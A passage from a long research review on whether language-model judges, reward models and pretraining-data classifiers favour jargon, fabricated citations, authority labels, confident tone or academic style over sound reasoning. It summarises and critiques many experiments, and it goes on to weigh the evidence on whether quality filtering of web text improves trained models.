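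The clearest result comes from the study's four reward models, which learn from human choices. When one version of a text had added jargon, the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They also chose the version with jargon much more often than people did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models disagreed with people too, but the largest gaps were for length and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). The result for reward models therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for judges.

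The reward models may favor jargon because of their training data. All four were trained on the same collection of comparisons, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people preferred the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. This pattern is weak, and the answers with jargon may have been better for other reasons, but training a model to predict people's choices can exaggerate it.

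A judge that disagrees with people may still be judging the reasoning well. The participants chose the answer they preferred, and they may have favored plain language because it was easier to read. People can also be too generous to jargon, as Cruz and Lombrozo found when they added it to circular explanations. The rewrites may have changed more than the vocabulary. In the blood-pressure example, the version with jargon adds that exercise promotes the breakdown of fat, while the plain version mentions only a healthy body weight. A judge could reasonably give credit for that extra step.

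Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, looked for a related preference in real academic writing. They used 99,277 journal articles that UK universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework (REF) 2021, a national assessment of research quality. Three OpenAI models scored each article from 1 to 4 on the basis of its title and abstract, following the instructions that the human assessors had received. Kousha and Thelwall averaged the scores and compared them with several measures of complexity. One was the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

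grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

Raising the average from 1.8 to 2.0 syllables per word adds about 2.4 grades, even if the longer words mean the same as the shorter ones. The formula measures word and sentence length, so it is only a rough guide to jargon.

ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to more complex abstracts in 23 of the 34 subject areas. Human scores showed the same tendency in only 9, and it was usually weaker. In engineering, for example, the correlation between score and grade level was 0.215 for ChatGPT and 0.073 for the human assessors. In philosophy, the human correlation was negative (−0.112).

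The comparison isn't quite fair, because the assessors' scores for individual articles no longer exist. Kousha and Thelwall had to give each article the average score of the department that submitted it, which hides differences between articles and weakens any correlation. They therefore repeated the analysis in six health and life science subjects, using 500 individually scored articles from each. The correlation was 0.329 for ChatGPT and 0.124 for the human scores in clinical medicine, and 0.218 and 0.037 in public health. These human scores are Thelwall's own estimates, though, not the REF panels' scores.

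Random noise could explain part of the remaining gap, because it also weakens correlations, and one person's scores are probably noisier than an average over many model runs. But to explain the whole gap in clinical medicine, noise would have to make up about 86% of the variance in the human scores (1 − (0.124/0.329)²), even if ChatGPT's averages had none, which seems too high.

Even a real difference between ChatGPT and people wouldn't prove that ChatGPT rewards complex wording, because long technical words often go with advanced methods, and ChatGPT may be rewarding the methods. Kousha and Thelwall mention an earlier study of tourism research in which ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to papers with complex statistics and lower scores to surveys. They acknowledge that they did not test cause and effect. Researchers could test it by rewriting the same abstracts in plainer words and scoring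 them again.

Differences other than length can easily affect the correlation between a text's length and its score. Longer abstracts got higher ChatGPT scores in 22 subjects and lower ones in 7. The correlation was 0.218 in history but −0.311 in clinical medicine, where many journals require structured abstracts and set strict word limits. A single preference for long or short texts couldn't produce both results.

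### Citations

In several experiments, researchers added invented references to an answer and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues found that fabricated citations could make language models' judgments less accurate. Ye and colleagues ran a similar test on 150 pairs of answers. A language model invented a plausible source, such as a book with an author, year and page number, and attached it to one answer in each pair. In their illustration, an answer that multiplies and adds a few small numbers gains a reference to page 45 of a book called "Understanding Basic Arithmetic", which has no bearing on whether the result is correct.

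As a baseline, Ye and colleagues also repeated comparisons without changing anything.

| Judge | Same verdict after adding a fake citation | Same verdict with no change | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.2% | 90.6% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 92.5% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 77.9% | 90.4% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 79.6% | 88.4% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 86.5% | 91.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.6% | 85.6% | 1.0 |

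On average, the fake citations changed about 11% more verdicts than chance, but the figure depends heavily on the judge. With 150 pairs, each percentage in the first column could be off by 5 to 8 points, so the results for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 may be noise. The baseline is also approximate, because it comes from a larger set of 439 pairs. All six judges are models from 2024 or earlier, and current judges may react differently.

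These percentages include changes in both directions, so they don't prove that the citations helped. Ye and colleagues' case studies suggest that they did, since the judges' stated reasons for preferring an answer included its citations. Invented web addresses had less effect than invented books and quotations. A reader could check a web address in seconds, so the judges weren't simply rewarding the sources that are easiest to verify.

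In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Alexander Wan and colleagues gave language models contested questions along with web pages that supported different answers. A page's relevance to the question strongly influenced the models, but scientific references and a neutral tone had little effect.

The results may differ because the tasks did. Wan and colleagues had models answer a question, whereas Ye and colleagues had models judge which of two answers was better. A model may ignore references when answering a question but still reward them when assessing writing. Scoring documents for quality is closer to judging answers, so the evidence from judges is probably the better guide.

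A label that claims authority can also influence a judge. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled the answers in each pair, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. They tested six judges, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, on 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. The judges tended to prefer texts labelled "human" to texts labelled "LLM", and both to texts of unknown origin. For the explanations, an "expert" label helped more than a "human" one.

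A true expert label, like a citation, can be a reason to trust a claim, but it should not affect a score for reasoning. Web pages often carry similar labels, such as an author's title or university.

The labels affected the judges' scores, but the judges' written explanations hardly ever mentioned them. When Marioriyad and colleagues compared the human, machine and unknown labels, the rate of mentions was typically zero and rarely exceeded 2%. In Ye and colleagues' case studies, by contrast, the explanations did mention citations as a reason for the judges' preferences. Reading explanations may therefore catch some style effects and miss others. FineWeb-Edu's annotator wrote a short justification for every grade, but a justification that discusses only content doesn't prove that content alone determined the grade.

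### What agreement with benchmark labels can show

Developers often defend a judge by reporting how well it agrees with the labels in a public benchmark. To test how much this agreement proves, Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors to identify which of two answers was labeled better in the benchmark, using only surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting, hedging words and short sequences of characters. They tested the predictors on pairs outside the training data.

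| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Accuracy from surface form alone |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Builders' choice of the better answer | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Builders' choice of the better answer | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Builders' choice of the better answer | 54.7% |

Random guessing would match 50% of the votes. In Norman and colleagues' audit, the 21 judges matched 78.8% to 85.1% of MT-Bench's human votes, excluding ties. Surface form alone therefore achieves about half of the best judge's improvement over random guessing, although the two studies used slightly different sets of votes. A judge could reach much of its agreement with human voters without assessing reasoning.

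This doesn't mean that the judges do so. Chen and colleagues trained their predictors on each benchmark's own labels, so the predictors learned whatever patterns worked there. A judge normally has no such training. Surface form can also correlate with quality, so we can't tell from the audit whether the MT-Bench voters were rewarding style or something that correlates with it. Even so, agreement with their votes is weak evidence that a judge understands arguments, because a judge that relied on surface form could also match many of those votes.

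Controlling for one surface feature can create a new shortcut. RewardBench limited the length of preferred answers to remove the advantage of long ones. In the released version, the preferred answer is the longer one in only 40.3% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. A judge biased against long answers would look better than it is.

RM-Bench comes closest to ruling out such shortcuts because it varies quality and style independently. Each better and worse answer is written in three styles, from plain to elaborate, which gives nine comparisons. The styles match in three, the better answer is more elaborate in three, and the worse answer is more elaborate in the other three. A judge that always picks the more elaborate answer, and guesses when the styles match, would therefore be right half the time across all nine. In Chen and colleagues' audit, choosing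 answers by surface form did little better than chance on RM-Bench.

A judge can be consistent and still biased, so testing consistency can't replace a design of this kind. When Norman and colleagues repeated their MT-Bench comparisons, Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts of the judges they retested, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest bias toward one position of all 21 judges.

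Even high accuracy on RM-Bench wouldn't show that a judge can assess reasoning, because one answer can be better than another without being better argued. To test this ability, a benchmark would have to vary style and reasoning independently, as the four versions of the camera argument do.

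## Do judges react to broken reasoning more than to changed style?

Judges react more to broken reasoning than to changed style in single sentences, although they still miss most of the broken reasoning. In whole papers, several older reviewing systems showed no measurable reaction to broken logic, while newer ones tend to score confident writing higher than heavily hedged writing. The evidence comes from five studies that edit style and substance separately, on texts ranging from one scientific claim to a full conference paper. None tests every combination of casual or scholarly style with sound or flawed arguments, as the four camera texts do, so each answers only part of the question.

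### Overclaiming in single sentences

Chen and colleagues measured invariance (*S*) and sensitivity (*R*) for seven language-model judges that assessed whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Harmless edits put the sentence into a more formal textbook register, reordered its clauses or changed its formatting. Damaging edits made the sentence overclaim by extending it to more situations (scope) or stating it more firmly (strength).

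Three annotators labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence in each pair had been edited. Any two of them agreed on about 85% of the pairs. A majority confirmed 246 of the 288 damaging edits, but only 96 of the 190 harmless ones. Nearly all the unconfirmed harmless edits were the 92 that added length, which Chen and colleagues dropped because the annotators agreed on them too rarely (69% for padding and 40% for elaboration). But the annotators agreed on 98% of the register shifts and confirmed 54 of 55 as harmless.

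On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits (*S* = 0.945) and changed it after 31.9% of damaging ones (*R* = 0.319).

| Edit | Type | Sentences | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the formatting | Harmless | 20 | 2.9% |
| Make the register more formal | Harmless | 54 | 5.3% |
| Reorder the clauses | Harmless | 22 | 8.4% |
| Remove a hedge the evidence requires | Strength | 48 | 21.0% |
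| Add an intensifier such as "substantially" | Strength | 49 | 23.5% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 34 | 29.9% |
| Restate one observation as a standing fact | Scope | 26 | 35.8% |
| Drop a condition | Strength | 33 | 37.9% |
| Extend the claim to another domain | Scope | 25 | 44.5% |
| Strengthen a quantifier, as from "some" to "all" | Scope | 31 | 44.5% |

Every damaging edit changed more verdicts than any harmless one. A judge that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would have an *R* of 1 − *S*, or about 0.055, and the actual *R* is nearly six times that. So the judges were responding to the claims and not only to the wording. But about two-thirds of the overclaims left the verdict unchanged, and removing a necessary hedge changed it only about one time in five.

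*S* is high partly because Chen and colleagues set each judge's cutoff to give an *S* of at least 0.90. They found that the judges have little sensitivity at that level of invariance. A judge that lowers its grade without crossing the cutoff appears to have missed the change, so Chen and colleagues treat *R* as a lower bound.

The averages also conceal a sixfold range in sensitivity.

| Judge | *S* | *R* | Same grade when repeated |
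|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 68% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 97% |

Llama 4 Scout's verdict stayed the same after nine out of ten edits that introduced an overclaim. It would still easily pass an ordinary reliability test, because its grades nearly always stay the same when it grades a text again or when the edits are harmless. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge most sensitive to broken reasoning. It repeated its exact grade less than half the time, but the fluctuations were small and rarely crossed the cutoff.

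Most of these judges are small, cheap models, and the strongest models may do much better. The results are still relevant to scoring web pages, because developers with many pages to grade tend to use small models to save money.

The judges changed their verdicts more often for overclaims of scope (38.3%) than for overclaims of strength (26.2%). The difference was in the same direction for all seven judges, and its 95% interval runs from 5 to 19 percentage points. Edit size doesn't explain it, because both kinds changed a sentence's length by about 5%. The distinction between scope and strength doesn't fully account for the results, though, since dropping a condition counts as a change of strength and judges caught it fairly often. After seeing the results, Chen and colleagues tried grouping the edits by whether they changed explicit content or only words of certainty and degree, such as "may"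 and "substantially", and this fit somewhat better. On either grouping, hedges are among the parts of an argument that judges are most likely to overlook.

The 5.3% figure for register also comes from a mild test. The original sentences were already scientific, and the edits made them somewhat more formal but had to keep their length within 10% of the original. The casual and scholarly camera texts differ much more in formality. A single sentence also has less room for academic style than a page, where formal vocabulary, citations and impersonal phrasing accumulate.

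### Checking a claim against a table

Academic wording also made little difference in a fact-checking experiment. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 open-weight models could tell if an image of a table or figure supported a scientific claim. Each claim was paired separately with the original image, which supported it, and an altered image, which refuted it. Another language model rewrote the claims in several ways, including in the style of papers at leading AI conferences. Each of the 11 models judged every combination of wording and image ten times, and the share of "support" answers was used as its probability of support.

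Academic-style rewriting did not significantly change any model's accuracy. When the evidence supported the claim, the rewrite moved the average probability of support by at most 0.027. Changing the evidence had a far larger effect on most models. With the original wording, Gemma 4 31B gave an average probability of support of 0.919 when the evidence supported the claim and 0.315 when it refuted the claim. This gap of 0.604 is about 30 times the shift that academic style caused in the model's average for supported claims. InternVL3-2B had the smallest gap, with averages of 0.840 and 0.810, so it made almost no use of the evidence.

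A cautious tone had a more consistent effect. It raised the probability of support for all 11 models, by 0.02 to 0.06 when the evidence supported the claim and by 0.02 to 0.09 when it refuted the claim. Some of this increase is justified, because "roughly 30%" is compatible with more tables than "30%". But the increase remained when Wu and colleagues excluded rewrites that put hedges before numbers or comparisons. Few answers changed, since most models' probabilities were already close to 0 or 1, but the same shift would matter more for borderline claims.

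The experiment has the same weakness as the sentence test because its claims came from scientific papers and were already fairly academic. Four researchers checked whether 282 rewrites kept the original meaning, but none of those were academic-style rewrites. The task is also easier than judging an argument, because the model is given the exact claim to check and the relevant evidence.

### Hollow and flawed research ideas

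A judge of research ideas has to decide for itself what matters in a text. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, built a test for such judges called SciStyleBench. They took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 produce variants. Each idea has 15 versions:

- Three are for comparison: the original, a paraphrase, and a plain version without rhetoric.
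- Five change the style. They are wordier, more visionary, more confident, more insistent on novelty, or more focused on applications.
- Three change the substance. The hollow version loses its substantive support but still sounds persuasive, the flawed version has logical weaknesses, and the enriched version has more substance.
- Four are mixtures, including a flawed idea in confident language and a hollow idea with claims of vision and novelty.

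Judges scored each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. They did this under three conditions: with no background literature, with papers from the same field, and with papers retrieved for that particular idea.

Ji and colleagues summarize the scores with three measures. The Style Bias Index (SBI) is meant to show how far style alone moves a score. If *J* is the judge's score, then for a styled version of an idea

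SBI = E[|(*J*(styled) − *J*(plain)) − (*J*(paraphrase) − *J*(plain))|],

where E is the average over ideas and scoring dimensions. The plain score cancels, so SBI is the average distance in points between the styled version and the paraphrase. Lower is better.

The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher score to the version with better substance. Each pair compares a plain version with an enriched, hollow, or flawed one. The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain language outscores a weak one in persuasive packaging. Higher is better for both rates, and a tie counts as a failure.

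Four general-purpose models, used as judges with no measures to reduce style bias, averaged 0.566 for SBI, 0.504 for SRR and 0.554 for AWR. These averages combine judges that differ greatly from one another, as their results across the three literature settings show.

| Judge | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.639 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.369 | 0.617 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.278 | 0.457 | 0.567 |
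| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.979 | 0.143 | 0.117 |

Qwen3.5-4B scored the strong plain idea above the weak, well-packaged one 90% of the time, so the paper's title doesn't describe this model. The larger Qwen3.5-27B scored the strong idea higher only 57% of the time. A bigger model therefore isn't necessarily a better judge of substance. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, lowers the averages considerably. The other three models average 0.624 for SRR and 0.700 for AWR.

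An SRR of 0.504 could come from a judge that picks at random, preferring the worse idea about half the time, or from one that recognizes the better idea in about half the pairs and gives equal scores in the rest. A finer scale might fix the second judge, but the first would need replacing.

OpenReviewer, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to review scientific papers, is an example of why SBI is misleading on its own. With papers from the same field as background, its SBI was only 0.078, which would suggest that style hardly affected its scores, but its SRR and AWR were both zero. Ji and colleagues conclude that its scores had collapsed to nearly the same value for everything.

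A high SBI isn't proof of bias either. The formula takes the size of each difference and ignores its sign, so random variation adds to it. If a judge's scores for the same text vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and follow a normal distribution, two scores differ by

2 × 0.5 / √π ≈ 0.56

points on average. A judge with no preference for any style could thus match the reported average of 0.566. Scoring the same paraphrase twice would give the baseline needed to tell noise from bias.

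Changing the style also moved the clarity score by 1.185 points, more than any other score. A wordier version can be less clear, so a change in that score is often correct. If the clarity figure covers the same judges and settings as the overall average, the other four dimensions moved by about 0.41 points on average.

Two annotators checked a sample of the style rewrites and judged that about 93% kept the scientific substance. (The sample was 320 pairs according to the paper's text but 240 according to its table.) The figure was 87.5% for rewrites that combined vision, novelty and application claims. This check doesn't show how often the hollow and flawed versions were actually worse. A judge can also improve its SRR without following the argument. For example, a judge that likes detail would prefer the enriched version to the plain one, so only the flawed versions test logic directly.

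Even modest shifts can change which ideas get selected. Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared the top of each ranking with the top of the ranking for the plain versions. Style changed 4.6% of the top 5 and 15.9% of the top 30, though some of that turnover may again be noise.

### Confident and hedged papers

Tone has a clearer effect on reviews of whole papers. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. In one pair of rewrites, one version sounded more confident and the other more hedged. Another pair imitated the English of native and non-native academic writers, without introducing grammatical errors. Six language models then reviewed the versions one at a time.

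The confident version got the higher overall score 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as the hedged one. The largest ratio came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version. Native-like English made little difference, with ratios from 0.9 to 1.3, none statistically significant. Four of the six models rated the native-like versions higher for clarity, but this didn't carry over to the overall score. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the models to give style substantial weight, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash clearly favored native-like writing, so they could evidently detect the difference but didn't reward it overall under the normal instructions.

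The hedged versions probably differed in more than style. They had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, far more than the 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions above the originals. The effect is therefore mainly a penalty for heavy hedging. A follow-up with three of the models supports this reading. Adding hedges to the confident papers lowered their scores, and adding emphatic words such as "clearly" to the hedged papers lowered those papers' scores further.

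Some of the hedges also changed what the papers claimed. In one sample rewrite, a method that works "while preserving" a paper's content becomes one that works "while seeking to preserve" it. The hedged version no longer claims that the method succeeds, so a reviewer could reasonably give it less credit. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked content with automated similarity measures, which scored the hedged versions as high as 0.998 out of 1. A measure that barely changes when a paper gains about 12 hedges per 1,000 words can't show that the paper's claims are still as strong.

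The scores for evidence are harder to defend. The models were asked to judge whether the experiments convincingly support the claims. The experiments were the same in both versions and the confident claims were, if anything, stronger, so this score should have stayed the same or fallen, but all six models tended to rate the evidence higher in the confident papers. Because the measurements did not change, a reviewer who doubted them because of constant hedging would be judging the writer's tone.

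### Papers with broken logic

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested the other half of the question. They began with 133 accepted papers from conferences on AI and language processing. A language model traced how each paper's results support its conclusions and how those support its main findings. It then broke one of these links and edited the text to match, in one of three ways:

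- It misstated a finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause.
- It added a result to a conclusion that none of the experiments had produced.
- It weakened or reversed a result but left the conclusion that depended on it. In one paper, this meant lowering a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807.

This produced 391 papers with damaged logic. Another 540 versions had only harmless changes, such as switching between active and passive sentences or American and British spelling, adding small language errors, and moving tables to the end.

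Three researchers checked 92 of the damaged versions and judged that 90% of the edits made the paper less sound. They often disagreed about individual cases, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.20. For some edits, the judgment depended on how strictly the reader took a word like "significant".

Twelve systems then reviewed the papers. They included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 with simple prompts, a multi-agent system, and models fine-tuned on peer reviews. Dycke and Gurevych compared how many comments concerned the soundness of the research, what share of the comments were positive, and what overall score the paper got. The effects of damaged logic and harmless edits did not differ significantly on any of these measures for any of the twelve systems.

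To confirm that their test could detect a good reviewer, Dycke and Gurevych simulated one that always mentioned the flaw and lowered the score. Its reactions to damaging and harmless edits differed by 1.70 standard deviations, averaged over the three measures. The largest difference for a real system was 0.13. But a reviewer that reacted the same way to only a tenth of the flaws would show a difference of about 0.17, so the test could easily miss a system that catches only a few flaws.

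The reviews also differed a great deal between an original paper and a harmlessly edited copy. Dycke and Gurevych found that, of all the points made in either review, only 27% to 57% appeared in both, depending on the system. The changes had no consistent direction, so average scores hardly moved, but this much variation makes it hard to detect a reaction to one broken link in the reasoning.

All of these systems use models that are now well behind the best available, so current judges may do better. The result is still a reason for caution about the models that graded training data for many existing classifiers. GPT-4o, which graded CuraWeb's documents, is from the same generation as the models in these systems.

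### Why register, tone and logic give different results

The way the studies report their results exaggerates some of the contrasts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the two versions different scores in 46% of the confident and hedged pairs and 40% of the native-like and non-native-like pairs. By that count, it was almost equally sensitive to both edits. But its preferences were lopsided for confidence (40% to 6%) and balanced for language (19% to 21%). Random variation produces balanced changes. A measure such as *S* counts both kinds of change as failures, while a ratio of preferences shows only the lopsided kind.

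The tone edits were also much heavier than the sentence edits. Confident and hedged papers differ by about 13 hedges per 1,000 words, or roughly 100 in an 8,000-word paper, while Chen and colleagues removed a single hedge. A judge that doesn't react to one "may" can still react to a hundred, because that many affect how it assesses the whole paper.

Broken logic has the opposite pattern, affecting the score less as the text gets longer. In a single sentence, the claim to check is obvious, but in a full paper the judge has to find the faulty step first. The flaw must then outweigh the rest of the paper to affect the overall score. A human reviewer who spotted one unsupported result in an otherwise good paper might also leave the score unchanged, but should mention the problem in the written review.

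Scoring web pages for reasoning combines these conditions. The rubric can ask directly about reasoning, as in the sentence test, which should help. But the judge still has to find the flaw in a whole document, and the page's style can affect the score even if the judge misses the flaw.

The style confound is most likely to reward bad reasoning when a writer deletes hedges. Deleting them from the sound scholarly camera text, for example, ought to lower its score. But judges of single sentences missed most edits that removed hedges, and reviewers of whole papers gave lower scores to text with many hedges. A writer who deletes necessary hedges is therefore unlikely to lose points for overclaiming, and may well gain some if the document was heavily hedged.

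## Does it matter if the selected documents train better models?

It matters for deciding whether to use a filter, since developers filter web pages to train better models. But a better model doesn't show whether the filter's scores measure reasoning, because the selected documents can also raise benchmark scores by covering useful topics, containing less junk or resembling exam questions.

### The practical case for filtering

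If documents selected by a classifier that prefers formal prose train a more capable model than randomly selected documents do, a developer has little reason to drop the classifier because it misjudges some blog posts. Filtering does improve models. In 2024, Penedo and colleagues reported that training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised a model's score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science exam questions. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so the model went from 8 to 12 points above chance on that test.

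Zhuang and colleagues later got a similar result with a different collection of text. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens chosen by the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and it averaged 45.76 on eight benchmarks. A model trained on 30 billion random tokens averaged 43.78, and one trained on 60 billion averaged 45.70, so the filter roughly halved the amount of text needed to reach that score. Choosing text by a combination of 25 quality scores raised the average to 47.01. The combined score also helped a model with 7.2 billion parameters, which averaged 55.24, compared with 52.12 for random selection.

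Developers now use training results both to build filters and to judge them. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes small models for personal devices, starts from the hypothesis that if text improves a language model, it also makes good training examples for a quality classifier. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares filters by training a small model on the text each filter selects and averaging that model's rank across benchmarks.

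### Does style or substance bring the gain?

FineWeb-Edu's results don't show whether style or substance improves the models, because its classifier responds to both. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, rated the two separately. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four criteria. For writing style, it chose the more "polished and beautiful" text. They had noticed that "polished" favors academic writing and "beautiful" favors literary writing. For educational value, the prompt listed clear explanations and step-by-step reasoning as examples of what a text might include.

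A smaller model learned to predict these judgments and rated 260 billion tokens of text. For each criterion, Wettig and colleagues trained new models on 30 billion tokens, selected in two ways. One was to take only the highest-rated documents. The other was to sample documents with probability proportional to

exp(*s*/2),

where *s* is the rating in standard deviations. A document two standard deviations above average is then about 2.7 times as likely to enter the training data as an average one, so the selection stays varied.

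Zhuang and colleagues tested the same four ratings alongside their own. The table gives the change in average benchmark score, in points, compared with random selection.

| Rating used to select text | Wettig and colleagues, highest-rated only | Wettig and colleagues, weighted sampling | Zhuang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational value | +1.8 | +1.8 | +2.38 |
| Facts and trivia | +0.9 | +1.3 | +2.27 |
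| Writing style | −1.5 | +0.1 | +2.05 |
| Required expertise | −1.0 | +1.1 | +1.51 |
| Readability | – | – | +2.11 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | – | – | +1.98 |
| Reasoning | – | – | +1.50 |

Selecting documents for educational value gave the best results in every column. In Wettig and colleagues' experiments, selecting for writing style barely helped, and training only on the most polished texts produced a worse model than training on randomly selected ones. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, selecting for writing style improved the model more than selecting by their own reasoning rating did.

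Zhuang and colleagues nevertheless say that writing style has minimal impact. Their method gave it a weight of 0.05% in the combined score, versus 5.64% for educational value and 4.44% for reasoning. But a rating that is useful alone can still get a low weight if the other 24 scores already favor the same pages. The method also optimized the weights for how well tiny models predict text, not for benchmark scores. The weights are a poor guide to what a score measures, since the FineWeb-Edu classifier got the same weight as the fraction of words that contain no letters (4.93%).

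The two studies used the same source of text, model size and number of tokens, but different benchmarks. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, selecting for style raised general knowledge scores by 4.35 points and lowered reading comprehension scores by 1.83, so the choice of benchmarks can easily change the average. Together, the studies suggest that selecting for substance helps more reliably than selecting for style, but they don't rule out a real benefit from style.

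Neither study isolates the effect of academic style. Polished texts differ from other texts in topic and author, and a rating for educational value may itself reward style. Wettig and colleagues also found pages about schools and universities that were rated highly but didn't teach anything.

Rewriting gives more direct evidence that style can help. Developers have rephrased web pages in Wikipedia style to improve training data, a method proposed in *Rephrasing the Web* (cited by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz). Niklaus and colleagues' results suggest that such a rewrite may make a page more useful for training without improving its argument.

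### Filtering for general text quality

In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) avoided selecting documents for educational value because they believed that doing so makes models too specialized in benchmark tasks. For their French and English models, they had Llama 3.1 70B label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. They then trained a classifier on the labels.

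The resulting Gaperon models wrote fluently but did poorly on benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 68.0% on six English benchmarks, while OLMo 2 7B, a similarly sized open model, averaged 77.7%. But when Llama 3.3 70B compared different models' continuations of stories, news and research abstracts, it often chose those from the Gaperon models. Llama 3.3 70B is closely related to the model that labeled the training documents, so its choices may reflect preferences the two models share.

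A smaller experiment by Godey and colleagues counts against the conclusion that filtering for general quality improves prose at the expense of knowledge. They trained four models on 50 billion tokens each, and the two best used FineWeb-Edu and the top 10% of pages as ranked by their own classifier. The filter may therefore not be the main reason for the final models' low scores. Godey and colleagues list other possible causes, including low-precision arithmetic and the timing of instruction data, though they doubt that these mattered much.

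They also found a reason to be cautious about benchmark gains. They mixed 35 questions and answers from three benchmarks into 99,965 web pages and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. The classifier for DCLM, another widely used training dataset, put all the added questions from MMLU and from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also tended to rank the benchmark questions high, but Gaperon's did not.

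A filter that keeps only the top-scoring 5% of web pages makes a benchmark question that leaked onto one of those pages about 20 times as common in the training data. Using a rough text search, Godey and colleagues found 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data for OLMo 2, which was filtered with the DCLM classifier, and 1% in the data for its predecessor.

Exam-like text may help even when the exact questions haven't leaked. Godey and colleagues trained a version of their model on benchmark test questions, which raised its English average from 68.0% to 74.0%. Its score on a healthcare benchmark left out of the training mix rose by up to 17 points, though its scores on three other unseen benchmarks changed much less. A filter that favors questions followed by worked answers could produce some of the same benefit, but Godey and colleagues did not measure how much of any filter's gain comes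 from this.

### Removing bad pages

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied classifiers that learn to distinguish a small reference set from ordinary web text, as GPT-3's filter did. They used these classifiers to select web pages with increasing strictness and trained models on each selection. For most reference sets, stricter selection raised accuracy on the ARC-Easy benchmark, but very strict selection often made the models worse at predicting the reference texts. The accuracy gains therefore didn't come simply from finding pages like those in the reference set.

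An ideal classifier of this kind gives a page *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*ref(*x*) / (*p*ref(*x*) + *p*web(*x*)),

where *p*ref and *p*web are the probabilities of such a page in the reference set and on the web. Suppose conversational explanations make up 20% of both, while textbook-style explanations make up 10% of the reference set and 1% of the web. The conversational ones score 0.5 and the textbook-style ones 0.91. A strict filter then drops the conversational explanations because they are common on the web, even though the reference set has twice as many of them. Sound everyday arguments could be lost in the same way.

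Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filtering is useful mainly because it removes bad pages. A filter can do that even if it can't rank the remaining pages by reasoning quality.

They also proposed a test of whether a score measures quality. If one set of texts is better than another, a model trained on the better set should predict the worse set at least as well as a model trained on the worse set. This mostly held when they made text worse by shuffling its words. It did not hold for the classifier's scores, which they describe as closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject. Their experiments did not include classifiers trained on rubric grades, so the conclusion may not fully apply to FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

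### What opinion writing adds

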